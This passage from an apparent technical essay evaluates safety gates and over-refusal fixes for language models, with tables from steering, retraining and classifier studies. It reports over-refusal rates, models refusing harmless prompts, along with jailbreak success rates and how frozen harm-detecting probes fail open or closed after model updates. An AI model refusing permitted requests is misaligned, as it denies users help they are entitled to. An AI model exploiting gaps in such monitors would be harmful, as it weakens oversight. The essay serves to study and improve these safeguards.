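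So a matched comparison can establish that the detector improved, but not how many of the avoided refusals are due to that improvement. Working that out requires a fixed scale for the scores. Calibrated probabilities of harm would be a reasonable choice, because a score of 0.3 would then mean the same thing before and after the intervention, though the result could still depend on whether the detector or the threshold is changed first. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) also points out that rank-based measures assess a detector's potential, and that assessing its actual value in a particular application requires other methods.

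### What two published rates can show

Most papers on over-refusal report refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts before and after the intervention, without a curve across thresholds. A threshold shift moves both rates in the same direction, so it can't fully explain a system that refuses more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. If both rates fall or both rise, one kind of error has decreased and the other has increased, which could reflect either better discrimination or only a threshold shift. Sampling error can also make it unclear whether one of the rates rose or fell.

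A change that trades catching fewer harmful prompts for flagging fewer harmless ones may also include a real improvement in discrimination. Suppose the developer in the running example sets the new detector's threshold at 1.2. The gate then catches 90.3% of harmful prompts and flags 11.5% of harmless ones, down from 95% and 36.1%. The old detector would have flagged 24.2% of harmless prompts at the same TPR, so the new one discriminates better.

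Trades are easier to judge against a baseline of random switching between two systems. If a developer sends each prompt to one system or the other at random, the expected rates lie on the straight line between the rates of the two systems. An intervention that lands on this line does no better than random switching.

The relevant published methods are not pure gates, so the evidence about detectors is again indirect. Some steer every prompt, one steers according to the task, and another retrains the model.

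### How the baseline changes the verdict

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with a refusal vector that acts on every prompt and therefore causes over-refusal. OPIUM replaces it with a new vector v, chosen to minimise

L(v) = ‖z_v(x_harmful) − z_r(x_harmful)‖² + λ · ‖z_v(x_harmless) − z_0(x_harmless)‖²

Here z is the model's activation at a later layer, its subscript shows whether the steering uses the new vector (v), the original refusal vector (r) or nothing (0), and λ sets the weight of the second term. The aim is for the model to behave as if steered on harmful prompts and unsteered on harmless ones. Aravindan and colleagues keep the new vector as long as the old one, so the optimisation can't succeed just by shrinking it. But the vector can still turn away from the refusal direction, which would also weaken its effect.

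They tested two models on 320 harmful prompts and 318 harmless prompts that look harmful. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts with which the model complied. The last column is the share of responses that were neither full nor partial answers.

| Model | Steering | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered in full | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 32.50% | 56.29% | 4.72% |
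| | Refusal vector | 14.06% | 38.36% | 11.64% |
| | OPIUM | 27.50% | 61.32% | 5.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.31% | 43.71% | 43.40% |
| | Refusal vector | 15.31% | 38.99% | 48.11% |
| | OPIUM | 20.31% | 41.01% | 45.91% |

Compared with the refusal vector, OPIUM raises full answers on Qwen by 23 points but nearly doubles attack success. Aravindan and colleagues acknowledge that OPIUM gives up part of the safety gain. They used the refusal vector at only one strength, and the results of Joad and colleagues suggest that a lower strength might have produced a similar trade-off.

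Attack success and the full-answer rate both improve by five points over the unsteered Qwen. The unpaired standard errors are 3.6 and 3.9 points respectively, so neither gain is convincing alone. A paired test would be more sensitive, since the same prompts went through both versions of the model. Each gain is a net change of 16 prompts, which would exceed two standard errors on a paired test if fewer than 64 prompts in total had changed outcome. The paper gives only totals for each version, so the comparison remains undecided.

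Outright refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly, from 15 to 18 out of 318, so over-refusal in the sense used here didn't fall. Any gain over the unsteered model therefore comes from turning partial answers into full ones.

OPIUM's optimisation may have improved on random switching for Qwen, but it did no better for Llama. Applying the refusal vector to a random 27% of prompts would give Qwen the same 27.5% attack success as OPIUM, with about 51% of harmless prompts answered in full. OPIUM answers 61% in full, and the ten-point gap is about twice its standard error. On Llama, applying the refusal vector to a random half of the prompts would give 20.3% attack success and 41.4% full answers, compared with OPIUM's 20.3% and 41.0%.

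With task-conditioned steering, the baseline matters in the opposite way. Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *SafeConstellations*, noticed that models often refuse to translate a text, or to classify its sentiment, because the text itself contains something harmful. For each task t, their method stores the average activations of answered prompts and of refused prompts at each layer. It then gives a new prompt the score

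s(t) = average over layers of [cos(h, answered average) − cos(h, refused average)]

where h is the prompt's activation at that layer. If the best-scoring task reaches 0.85 and is on a list of benign tasks, the method steers the model towards answering. Otherwise it leaves the model alone. This is a threshold on the task and not on harm, and, as with other gates that suppress refusal, raising it makes the system refuse *more*.

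Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared task-conditioned steering on Llama-3.1-8B with global ablation, which removes a single refusal direction from the activations on every prompt. Before either intervention, the model refused 55% of the benign tasks and 65% of the harmful requests. Global ablation reduced refusals to 25% of the benign tasks and 20% of the harmful requests, while task-conditioned steering reduced them to 0% and 30%.

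Task-conditioned steering is therefore better than global ablation on both rates. Compared with the unmodified model, it reduces over-refusal but loses more than half of the correct refusals. The samples are small, at 48 over-refusals and 75 harmful refusals, and each experiment ran only once. If the percentages are shares of those samples, the difference in over-refusal between the two methods is far too large to be noise, but the ten-point difference in correct refusals is only about 1.4 standard errors.

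Maskey and colleagues summarise each method by dividing the fall in over-refusal by the fall in correct refusals, which gives 0.67 for global ablation and 1.57 for task-conditioned steering. They treat a ratio below 1 as a sign that the intervention damages safety more than it helps. But 0.85 is a fairer reference point, because overriding refusals at random would shrink both rates in proportion from their starting values of 55% and 65%, giving a ratio of 55/65. Task-conditioned steering is well above that. It eliminated over-refusal while lowering the correct-refusal rate to 30%. At the same correct-refusal rate, random overriding would leave about 25% over-refusal, and moving a threshold along an equal-spread curve would leave about 22%. A threshold shift is therefore a poor explanation of this result, even though the method also lost correct refusals compared with the unmodified model.

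It's less clear that the system became better at recognising *harm*. Translation and sentiment analysis count as benign here whatever the text says, and the prompts for each task follow a template. A simple probe identifies the task with 80% accuracy at the model's first layer and 99% by the sixth. A method can therefore do very well on this test by recognising the words "Translate the following sentence", without judging the content. That may suit a translation service, but it wouldn't help a general chatbot distinguish a harmful question about poison from a benign one.

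Maskey and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Correct refusals in Llama lie mostly along one direction, which captures 79.7% of the variation between tasks, while the best single direction for over-refusals captures only 46.9%. If the two kinds of refusal are that different inside the model, an intervention should be able to reduce over-refusals and spare most correct refusals. But the gap is much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (78.9% against 74.6%) and Gemma-3-4B (73.5% against 67.3%).

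### Improvements that cost little safety

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tried to prevent over-refusal before safety training creates it. Their argument is that when a model learns to refuse a toxic prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ rises roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x):

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much a parameter update that changes the model's output on x also changes its output on x′. It was high between toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound toxic, and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so training the model to refuse the toxic prompts also made it refuse the harmless ones more often.

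Lu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage before the usual safety training. This stage pushes apart the middle-layer activations of 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes while keeping the later layers frozen. They compared the resulting model with one given only the usual training and with another that had the harmless look-alikes added to its usual training data. OR-Bench and PHTest are two of their five sets of harmless prompts, and the safety figure covers 938 toxic prompts.

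| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Usual | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | Usual, with look-alikes | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| | Usual, with look-alikes | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 71% | 91% | 94% |
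| Llama-3-8B | Usual | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| | Usual, with look-alikes | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 85% | 90% | 91% |

On the smallest model, contrastive refinement improves both safety and over-refusal compared with the usual training, and the nine-point gain in safety is more than four standard errors. On Qwen2.5-7B, refusals on OR-Bench fall from 66% to 29%, while safety falls by one point, about the size of its standard error. If safe responses are counted as refusals, a one-point loss of safety along an equal-spread curve would have reduced the OR-Bench refusals only to about 63%.

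The Llama figures include a nearly matched comparison. The version with look-alikes and the version with contrastive refinement both give safe responses to 91% of toxic prompts, but the version with contrastive refinement answers more harmless prompts on all five sets. Both versions were trained on the same look-alikes, so extra data can't explain the difference. This is probably the best evidence from the recent methods that an intervention improved discrimination.

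Lu and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts by searching for stock phrases, but used a separate model to judge whether responses to toxic prompts were safe. A safe response needn't be a refusal, so the safety figure isn't quite a TPR. A change in how the model words its refusals could also affect only the count for harmless prompts. The extra stage reduced some general ability too, as Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 56% to 51%.

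Lu and colleagues also tracked both rates through the safety training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which yields something like an ROC curve with training time in place of the threshold. With the usual training, the model answered far fewer harmless prompts as it learned to reject toxic ones, but when contrastive refinement came first, it kept answering most of them. However, the harmless prompts in this test came from XSTest, which also supplied the 250 look-alikes for training, so the curve probably overstates the method's benefit.

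### An early attempt with a single vector

The idea of separating the two kinds of refusal is older than these methods. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, extracted a true-refusal vector v from harmful prompts and a false-refusal vector w from harmless ones that look harmful. Removing w from the activations of Llama-2-7B made the model answer harmless prompts, but it also raised compliance with harmful ones from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore took out the part of w that overlaps with v, and removed only the remainder:

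w′ = w − λ · v · (v · w)

where v has length 1. At λ = 1 the overlap is gone completely, and lower values leave some of it in. In further tests they also added a multiple α of the true-refusal vector back to the activations. Some of their results for Llama-2-7B are:

| λ | α | Harmful requests answered (JailbreakBench) | Harmless requests answered (OR-Bench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | | 3% | 14.8% |
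| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 65.6% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 9% | 89.8% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 24% | 96.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3% | 45.3% |

Lowering λ with α at 0 makes the model answer more harmless and harmful requests alike, much as loosening a gate would. But in the last row, the model answers three times as many harmless requests as the unmodified model and no more harmful ones. This is a matched comparison, though Wang and colleagues didn't present it as one, and it supports a real improvement in discrimination.

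The match is approximate, because 3% is only three requests out of 100 and the true rates could easily differ by several points. The row shows one of 36 combinations of λ and α, and Wang and colleagues also took the prompts for w from OR-Bench-Hard. A match on plain requests like these would not show that the model resists jailbreaks equally well.

Lu and colleagues later tried single-vector ablation on newer models, with uneven results. On Qwen2.5-7B it did about as well as their own method, raising the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 34% to 71% while safety fell from 95% to 93%. It made Qwen2.5-1.5B stricter, raising safety from 72% to 78% but reducing the share of OR-Bench prompts answered from 72% to 54%. On Llama-3-8B both figures fell, from 59% to 53% on OR-Bench and from 93% to 91% on safety. Lu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and tuned its strengths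 separately for each model, so poor settings may explain some of the failures. Even so, developers can't assume that an intervention that improved discrimination in one model will do so in another.

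## The case for comparing at the deployed, unchanged threshold

A user whose harmless question gets blocked never sees a score or an ROC curve. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for Claude users, says only that the filters found content matching certain threats and that they sometimes flag normal content by mistake. On the third view, an evaluator should therefore keep the developer's threshold and count the gate's decisions before and after the change. A matched comparison moves a threshold that did not change in deployment, so its results describe a system that is not in use.

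In the running example, a matched comparison shows no change after the uniform drop in scores. But at the deployed threshold, the gate now lets through 125 more of the 1,000 harmless prompts and 50 more of the 1,000 harmful ones. Both changes are real, and a developer who handles complaints or misuse needs to know about them.

A frozen-threshold comparison can't separate a better detector from drifting scores, or either of them from a change in what people ask. *SpecGuard* (2026), which studies a detector of hidden backdoors in language models rather than a refusal gate, reports that the detector's average score on clean text ranged from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for math problems. A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may therefore be badly wrong for another. Comparing last month's refusals with this month's requires either some assurance that the traffic was similar or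 a fixed set of prompts run through both versions.

### Scores that drift under a fixed threshold

The best evidence on frozen thresholds comes from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained a linear probe to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor, kept the probe and threshold, and ran the same prompts again. They did this for 16 public updates of open-weight models, testing two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. This is direct evidence about a gate, unlike most of the results on steering and system prompts, although they counted flags, not refusals.

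They say that a gate "fails closed" if its FPR at least doubles and "fails open" if it falls to half or less. The gate failed closed in ten cases, failed open in one and stayed between those limits in seven. Six of the 18 cases show the range:

| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before | TPR after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
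| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Tulu-3-8B, before and after preference training | 0.8 | 82.5% | 77.8% | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

(A base model has learned only to continue text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

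The first row has the largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is a little higher than those two rates imply because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the benign prompts. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and no other case had a larger change. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before, but it flagged roughly one benign prompt in seven. It also caught twice as many harmful prompts, and TPR rose in all ten cases that failed closed.

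The last row is the case to worry about when over-refusal falls. FPR dropped to about a twentieth of its old value, which looks impressive by itself, but the share of harmful prompts the gate caught fell from 74% to 37%. If FPR was 1% before the update, the signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 3.0 before and 2.9 after, while c rises from about 0.8 to 1.8. Even allowing for the equal-spread assumption, this looks very much like a looser gate, although the threshold did not change.

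The FPR on ordinary benign prompts can also miss changes on the prompts that matter most for over-refusal. Shire and Kim ran the probes on 250 XSTest prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. After the Phi update, the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of these as before, although its FPR on ordinary benign prompts rose only 17%. After the Mistral instruct update, it flagged about a quarter as many as before.

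An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have missed all this. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, proposed calling a frozen probe stale when its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases meets either criterion. Shire and Kim tried a check based on these criteria at other layers of the models in the first phase of their study. It caught 1.9% of the cases where FPR had doubled or halved. Estimating the new FPR from the mean and spread of stored benign scores caught 91.8% and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest.

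But an update can also make the ranking worse. In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, it fell that much in only about 2% of cases. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median loss over all updates was 0.024 in AUROC and ten points in TPR at an FPR of 1%. Shire and Kim found a smaller median loss of about 0.009 in their own LoRA runs and couldn't explain the difference. So after fine-tuning, a change at a frozen threshold may come from drifting scores, a worse detector or both.

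### What moves the false-positive rate

Shire and Kim account for most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their two-moment model replaces each old score x with

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold. This shifts and stretches the old distribution but keeps its shape.

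A hypothetical example shows why both numbers matter. Suppose benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. Raising the mean by 0.5 increases the FPR to 3.4%, and raising the standard deviation by 10% increases it to 1.7%. Together they increase it to 4.8%, nearly five times the target. The same two changes would increase the FPR of a gate with a 5% target to 14.9%, about three times its target. The real gates behaved similarly. Six of the 18 cases failed in either direction at a 5% target, compared with 11 at 1%.

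For the second phase of the study, Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had any scores. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in FPR in 90.5% of them. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because FPR barely moved in most of these combinations. In the 22 where it did move, the model came that close 77% of the time, compared with 41% for a version that shifts the mean and ignores the spread. So a uniform shift of all scores, as in the running example, is often too simple. The model also takes μ₁ and σ₁ from the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces, so it explains the change rather than forecasting it.

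The formula covers only benign scores. If harmful scores had also followed it, the ROC curve would not have changed. AUROC changed only slightly, so harmful scores probably changed in roughly the same way.

Most of the failures occurred in the first phase, where the gate failed closed in eight of nine cases. In the second phase, it failed closed in two cases and open in one. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turned a base model into an instruct model, while the second phase mostly covered new releases and further training steps of instruct models. This could suggest that turning a base model into an instruct model disrupts a gate and that later updates usually don't.

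Shire and Kim rightly don't draw that conclusion. In the first phase, they gave every model the bare prompt, even the instruct models, which normally receive it inside a chat template. In the second, they used the templates, more data, and a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing the updates. How the probe reads the prompt clearly matters. When they repeated the second phase with activations from the last position of the templated prompt, instead of an average over the user's words, no update failed closed, and the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had failed closed before, failed open. That rerun also chose new layers, so the position may not be the only reason for the change.

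In a more controlled experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same starting model, Mistral-7B, separately on Alpaca (general instructions) and PKU-SafeRLHF (safety data). Training on the safety data moved the old gate's FPR more than five times as far from its target, on a log scale, as training on Alpaca did, and raised its TPR much more. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. This is tentative because they did only one training run per dataset. If it's right, training a model to refuse *less* could move scores the other way and leave an old gate flagging too little, but they did not test such training.

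### Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts

After an update, a developer can put the FPR back without any new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and moved the threshold to the point that flags 1% of them. In all nine cases of the first phase this brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It didn't bring back the old TPR, as the Mistral update with the largest rise shows:

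| Comparison | FPR before | FPR after | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unchanged | 1.01% | 15.12% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| Threshold re-set to a 1% FPR | 1.01% | about 1% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| Threshold re-set to the old TPR | 1.01% | about 1.4% (estimated) | 39.6% | 39.6% |

The last row is an estimate, because Shire and Kim didn't run that comparison. It comes from drawing a straight line between the two known post-update points on axes of z(TPR) and z(FPR). On this estimate, the update made the detector slightly worse, and nearly all of the fifteenfold rise in flags came from scores drifting past a fixed threshold.

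On a second dataset, re-setting the threshold after the same update gave a TPR of 62.6%, down from 71.3%. AUROC had fallen by only 0.004 on that dataset, but AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve, and an FPR of 1% is a very small part of that curve. In the other seven cases, TPR after the re-set was close to its old value or above it. A developer who re-sets a gate to its target FPR may therefore catch more or fewer harmful prompts than before, and has to measure which.

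### Matching on false positives or on true positives

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, makes the practical case for matching on FPR. Security teams retrain their detectors constantly, and each new version scores on a slightly different scale. Attacks change quickly and are hard to collect, while benign traffic is plentiful and fairly stable. So Berlin converts every release's scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means an FPR of 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%. A team that blocks everything above 0.5 can keep that rule when the detector changes.

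This complicates the third view. In a system like Berlin's, the raw threshold changes with every release while the developer holds the FPR constant, so an FPR-matched comparison describes the system people use. But because the match fixes the FPR, an improvement in the detector can appear only as a higher TPR, not as a lower FPR. Berlin explicitly says that calibration doesn't measure detection. A detector that catches almost nothing could still have perfectly calibrated false positives, so Berlin compares candidate releases separately, by their TPR at a fixed FPR.

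*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) keeps a probe frozen while fine-tuning the model under it, then measures the probe's accuracy at three thresholds: the old one, one re-set to flag 5% of benign prompts, and the best one that the labels allow. The best threshold shows the most accuracy that re-setting the threshold could recover, so any remaining loss must come from the scores themselves.

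Matching on TPR suits the claim that a developer reduced over-refusal without giving up safety, because it fixes what the developer promised to keep and measures what the developer says improved. Matching on FPR suits a service with a fixed budget for false alarms, or one with few labelled harmful prompts. If one detector's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, both methods favour the same detector. If the curves cross, they may not. In this invented example, harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both detectors:

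| Detector | Harmful scores | FPR at a TPR of 95% | TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 36.1% | 37.2% |
| New | mean 2.3, standard deviation 1.5 | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The new detector catches more harmful prompts when false alarms have to be very rare, but it is much worse when the gate has to catch nearly all harmful prompts. An evaluator should therefore match the detectors near the operating point where the gate will run. Matching under either condition introduces sampling error from the prompts used to set the match.

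The choice of harmless prompts matters as well, because a gate can keep its TPR and still have a high FPR on the prompts that most resemble harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes probes that, at unchanged thresholds, caught at least 94% of new harmful requests from the same source as their training data. At the same thresholds, each probe also flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless prompts that were closely paired with harmful ones.

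### How Anthropic compares its deployed classifiers

Deployed gates change often. Anthropic says it can respond to a newly discovered jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, by generating similar prompts and training a new classifier on them. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic also said when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described its classifiers and twofold since Claude Opus 4. The claim as quoted doesn't include a detection rate, so it describes what users experience but doesn't show whether the classifiers got better or just flagged less.

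Anthropic's papers give more detail, though their classifiers check the model's replies as well as the prompts, unlike the gates discussed so far. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version refused about 1.74%, and another, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The training data, the underlying classifier model and the thresholds all changed between the prototype and the later versions, so the drop in refusals can't be attributed to any one of them.

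They also didn't hold detection fixed. For the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below set limits, such as an increase of 0.5 points on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. However, they took a sample of the attacks made on the prototype and replayed it against the improved version that refused 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded. Both errors fell, so a looser threshold can't be the whole explanation. But the test favours the newer version because people had designed those attacks to beat the older one, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the results may not be fully representative.

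In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four successive systems. They set most of the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, which roughly matches the systems on false-positive rate, and let detection vary. To measure robustness, they paid people to attack each system and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

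| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate checks of prompt and reply) | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier (reads the reply together with the prompt) | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade (a cheap classifier, then a better one) | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production grade (a linear probe, then a probe and classifier together) | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

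Cunningham and colleagues' final system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the last generation. A fair estimate of the reduction is therefore about a third, though the two rates come from different periods of traffic. They emphasise the much larger gap between 0.05% and the earlier paper's 0.38%, but that comparison is weak. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it came from a system with different rules guarding a different model.

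Refusals and the rate of vulnerabilities both fell from the last generation to the final system, as we would expect from better discrimination. But the vulnerability counts are tiny. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the payments and some of the questions along the way. Between the last two systems, refusals rose by over a third while the vulnerability rate fell, which a stricter gate could also have caused.

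Their tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks are a cleaner comparison, because every classifier ran at the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. A probe combined with a small classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the combination's weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so the result is reasonable evidence of a better detector at a fixed FPR. However, the FPR was fixed only on WildChat, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

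## Whether to match the gate or the whole system

Even if an evaluator holds a gate's TPR at 95% before and after a change, the two systems may refuse different shares of harmful prompts. The model behind the gate also refuses some prompts, and the change can affect those refusals.

Out of N harmless prompts, the gate flags f · N, where f is its FPR. The system refuses a share r₁ of the flagged prompts and a share r₀ of the (1 − f) · N prompts that the gate lets through. Adding the two groups of refusals and dividing by N gives

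over-refusal = f · r₁ + (1 − f) · r₀

For harmful prompts, let t be the gate's TPR, and let q₁ and q₀ be the system's refusal rates on flagged and unflagged prompts. Then

harmful prompts refused = t · q₁ + (1 − t) · q₀

In the running example only the gate refuses, so r₁ and q₁ are 1, and r₀ and q₀ are 0. With a more realistic model, matching the gate and matching the system can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the model refuses 60% of the harmful prompts that the gate misses and 10% of the harmless ones it lets through. The developer then fine-tunes the model to be more helpful, and these rates fall to 20% and 2%. The detector is a separate classifier, so its scores don't change.

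| | TPR of the gate | FPR of the gate | Harmful prompts refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 95% | 36.1% | 98% | 42.5% |
| After, gate matched | 95% | 36.1% | 96% | 37.4% |
| After, system matched | 97.5% | 48.4% | 98% | 49.4% |

With the gate matched, over-refusal falls by five points, but the system now answers 40 of 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 20. To get back to 20, the developer has to tighten the gate, which leaves over-refusal seven points higher than before fine-tuning. In this case the model became more likely to answer every kind of prompt, so a matched gate can hide the same trade-off as a loosened one.

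The last row assumes that the 20% and 2% stay the same when the threshold moves. In practice they may not, because moving the threshold changes which prompts the gate lets through. For a gate with a canned refusal, loosening it from an FPR of f to f′ lowers over-refusal by

(f − f′) · (1 − m)

where m is the share of the newly unflagged harmless prompts that the model refuses anyway. If a prompt that looks harmful to the detector also tends to look harmful to the model, m will be high and users will notice much less of a change than the FPR suggests.

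### One detector, two responses

Bosco and Srinivasan ran both their steered system and their canned-refusal system on Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open-weight model, so this arithmetic can be checked on a real gate. On OR-Bench-Hard, the shared probe flags 21% of the harmless prompts. The model alone refuses 32.5% of the set, the canned-refusal system refuses 47.5%, and the steered system refuses 46.3%.

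For the canned refusal, r₁ is 1, so 0.475 = 0.21 + 0.79 · r₀, and r₀ is about 33.5%. The steered system refused 94% of flagged prompts. With these two rates, the identity gives 0.21 · 0.94 + 0.79 · 0.335, or 46.2%, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

A set of 80 prompts with 17 flagged would produce all of these percentages. The model alone would then refuse 26, the canned system 38 and the steered system 37, so the two gated systems would differ by one prompt. Without a gate, the model would have refused five of the 17 flagged prompts. That rate of 29% is slightly below its rate on the other prompts, so m isn't especially high here. Eliminating every false alarm would cut the canned system's over-refusal by 15 points, from 47.5% to 32.5%. A better detector couldn't lower it further, because the remaining refusals come from the model itself.

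This experiment is informative because both systems use the same detector and threshold. They therefore have the same f, and since both give the same ordinary reply to an unflagged prompt, they also have the same r₀. The difference between their over-refusal rates is f · (1 − r₁), where only r₁ depends on the response. If steering had done nothing, the gap would have been 15 points instead of about one. If each system had used its own detector, it would have been hard to tell a gentler response to flagged prompts from a gate that fired less often.

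Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that steering has no advantage over the canned refusal. Both systems also stopped every attack in this test. The probe flagged almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts, so both systems had the model's own over-refusal rate of 2%, and those prompts couldn't have shown a difference between steering and the canned refusal.

The tie also depends on limiting replies to 64 tokens. When Bosco and Srinivasan allowed 256 tokens, the success rate of one common jailbreak against the steered system rose from 5% to 17.5%, and that of a role-playing jailbreak rose from 30% to 55%. Most of the longer replies were broken text, so these figures are rough. The canned system's results wouldn't have changed, because the probe reads only the prompt and the canned refusal is the same under either limit. So two systems with identical gates can agree on 64-token replies and differ on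 longer ones.

They also ran the opposite comparison, keeping the steering and removing the gate. With steering on every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86% of harmless XSTest prompts. With the gate, it refused 12%. The first jailbreak succeeded 5% of the time in both cases, so the comparison is matched at the level of the whole system, and the 74-point improvement comes entirely from the gate. However, this test favors the gate, because the probe had learned from similar prompts and flagged none of these, compared with 21% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

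### A better detector at the same false-alarm rate

A claim about detection alone can be tested without generating replies. Bosco and Srinivasan tested two ways of building a detector for Falcon-Mamba from only 64 labelled prompts. One computes a harm direction directly from those prompts. The other uses them to translate a harm direction from Llama-3.1-8B into Falcon-Mamba's activations. They scored both methods on each of eight categories of harm in XSTest, leaving the scored category out of the labelled prompts each time.

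| FPR allowed | Harmful prompts caught, direction computed directly | Harmful prompts caught, direction translated from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.9% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 62.8% | 74.2% |

Because false alarms are matched, the 11.4-point gain in the second row reflects better detection. The translated direction also had a higher AUROC (0.92 against 0.87, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.013 to 0.080) and did better in seven of the eight categories. However, it drew on more information, since the original direction came from plentiful labels in Llama. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

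Bosco and Srinivasan note that a gate built on the better detector won't necessarily have the same advantage as the detector itself. The benefit to users depends on how the model responds to the prompts that the weaker detector misses. Falcon-Mamba by itself gave harmful help on 10.5% of plainly worded harmful prompts. If the extra prompts caught were like those, catching them would prevent about one harmful reply per 100 harmful prompts. Under the first jailbreak, the unprotected model failed on 98% of prompts, so catching the same number of extra prompts would prevent about 11 harmful replies per 100. Both estimates are rough because they combine results from different sets of prompts.

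Sometimes a real improvement in a gate doesn't show up in ordinary system tests. An early version of the Falcon-Mamba probe flagged 78% of harmless prompts that Bosco and Srinivasan had wrapped in a jailbreak template, apparently because it had learned to recognise the template. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to its training data reduced this to zero, and the probe still flagged every wrapped harmful prompt. Attack success didn't change. An evaluator would have needed wrapped harmless prompts, or the probe's decisions on them, to see the difference.

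### Which part of the system refused?

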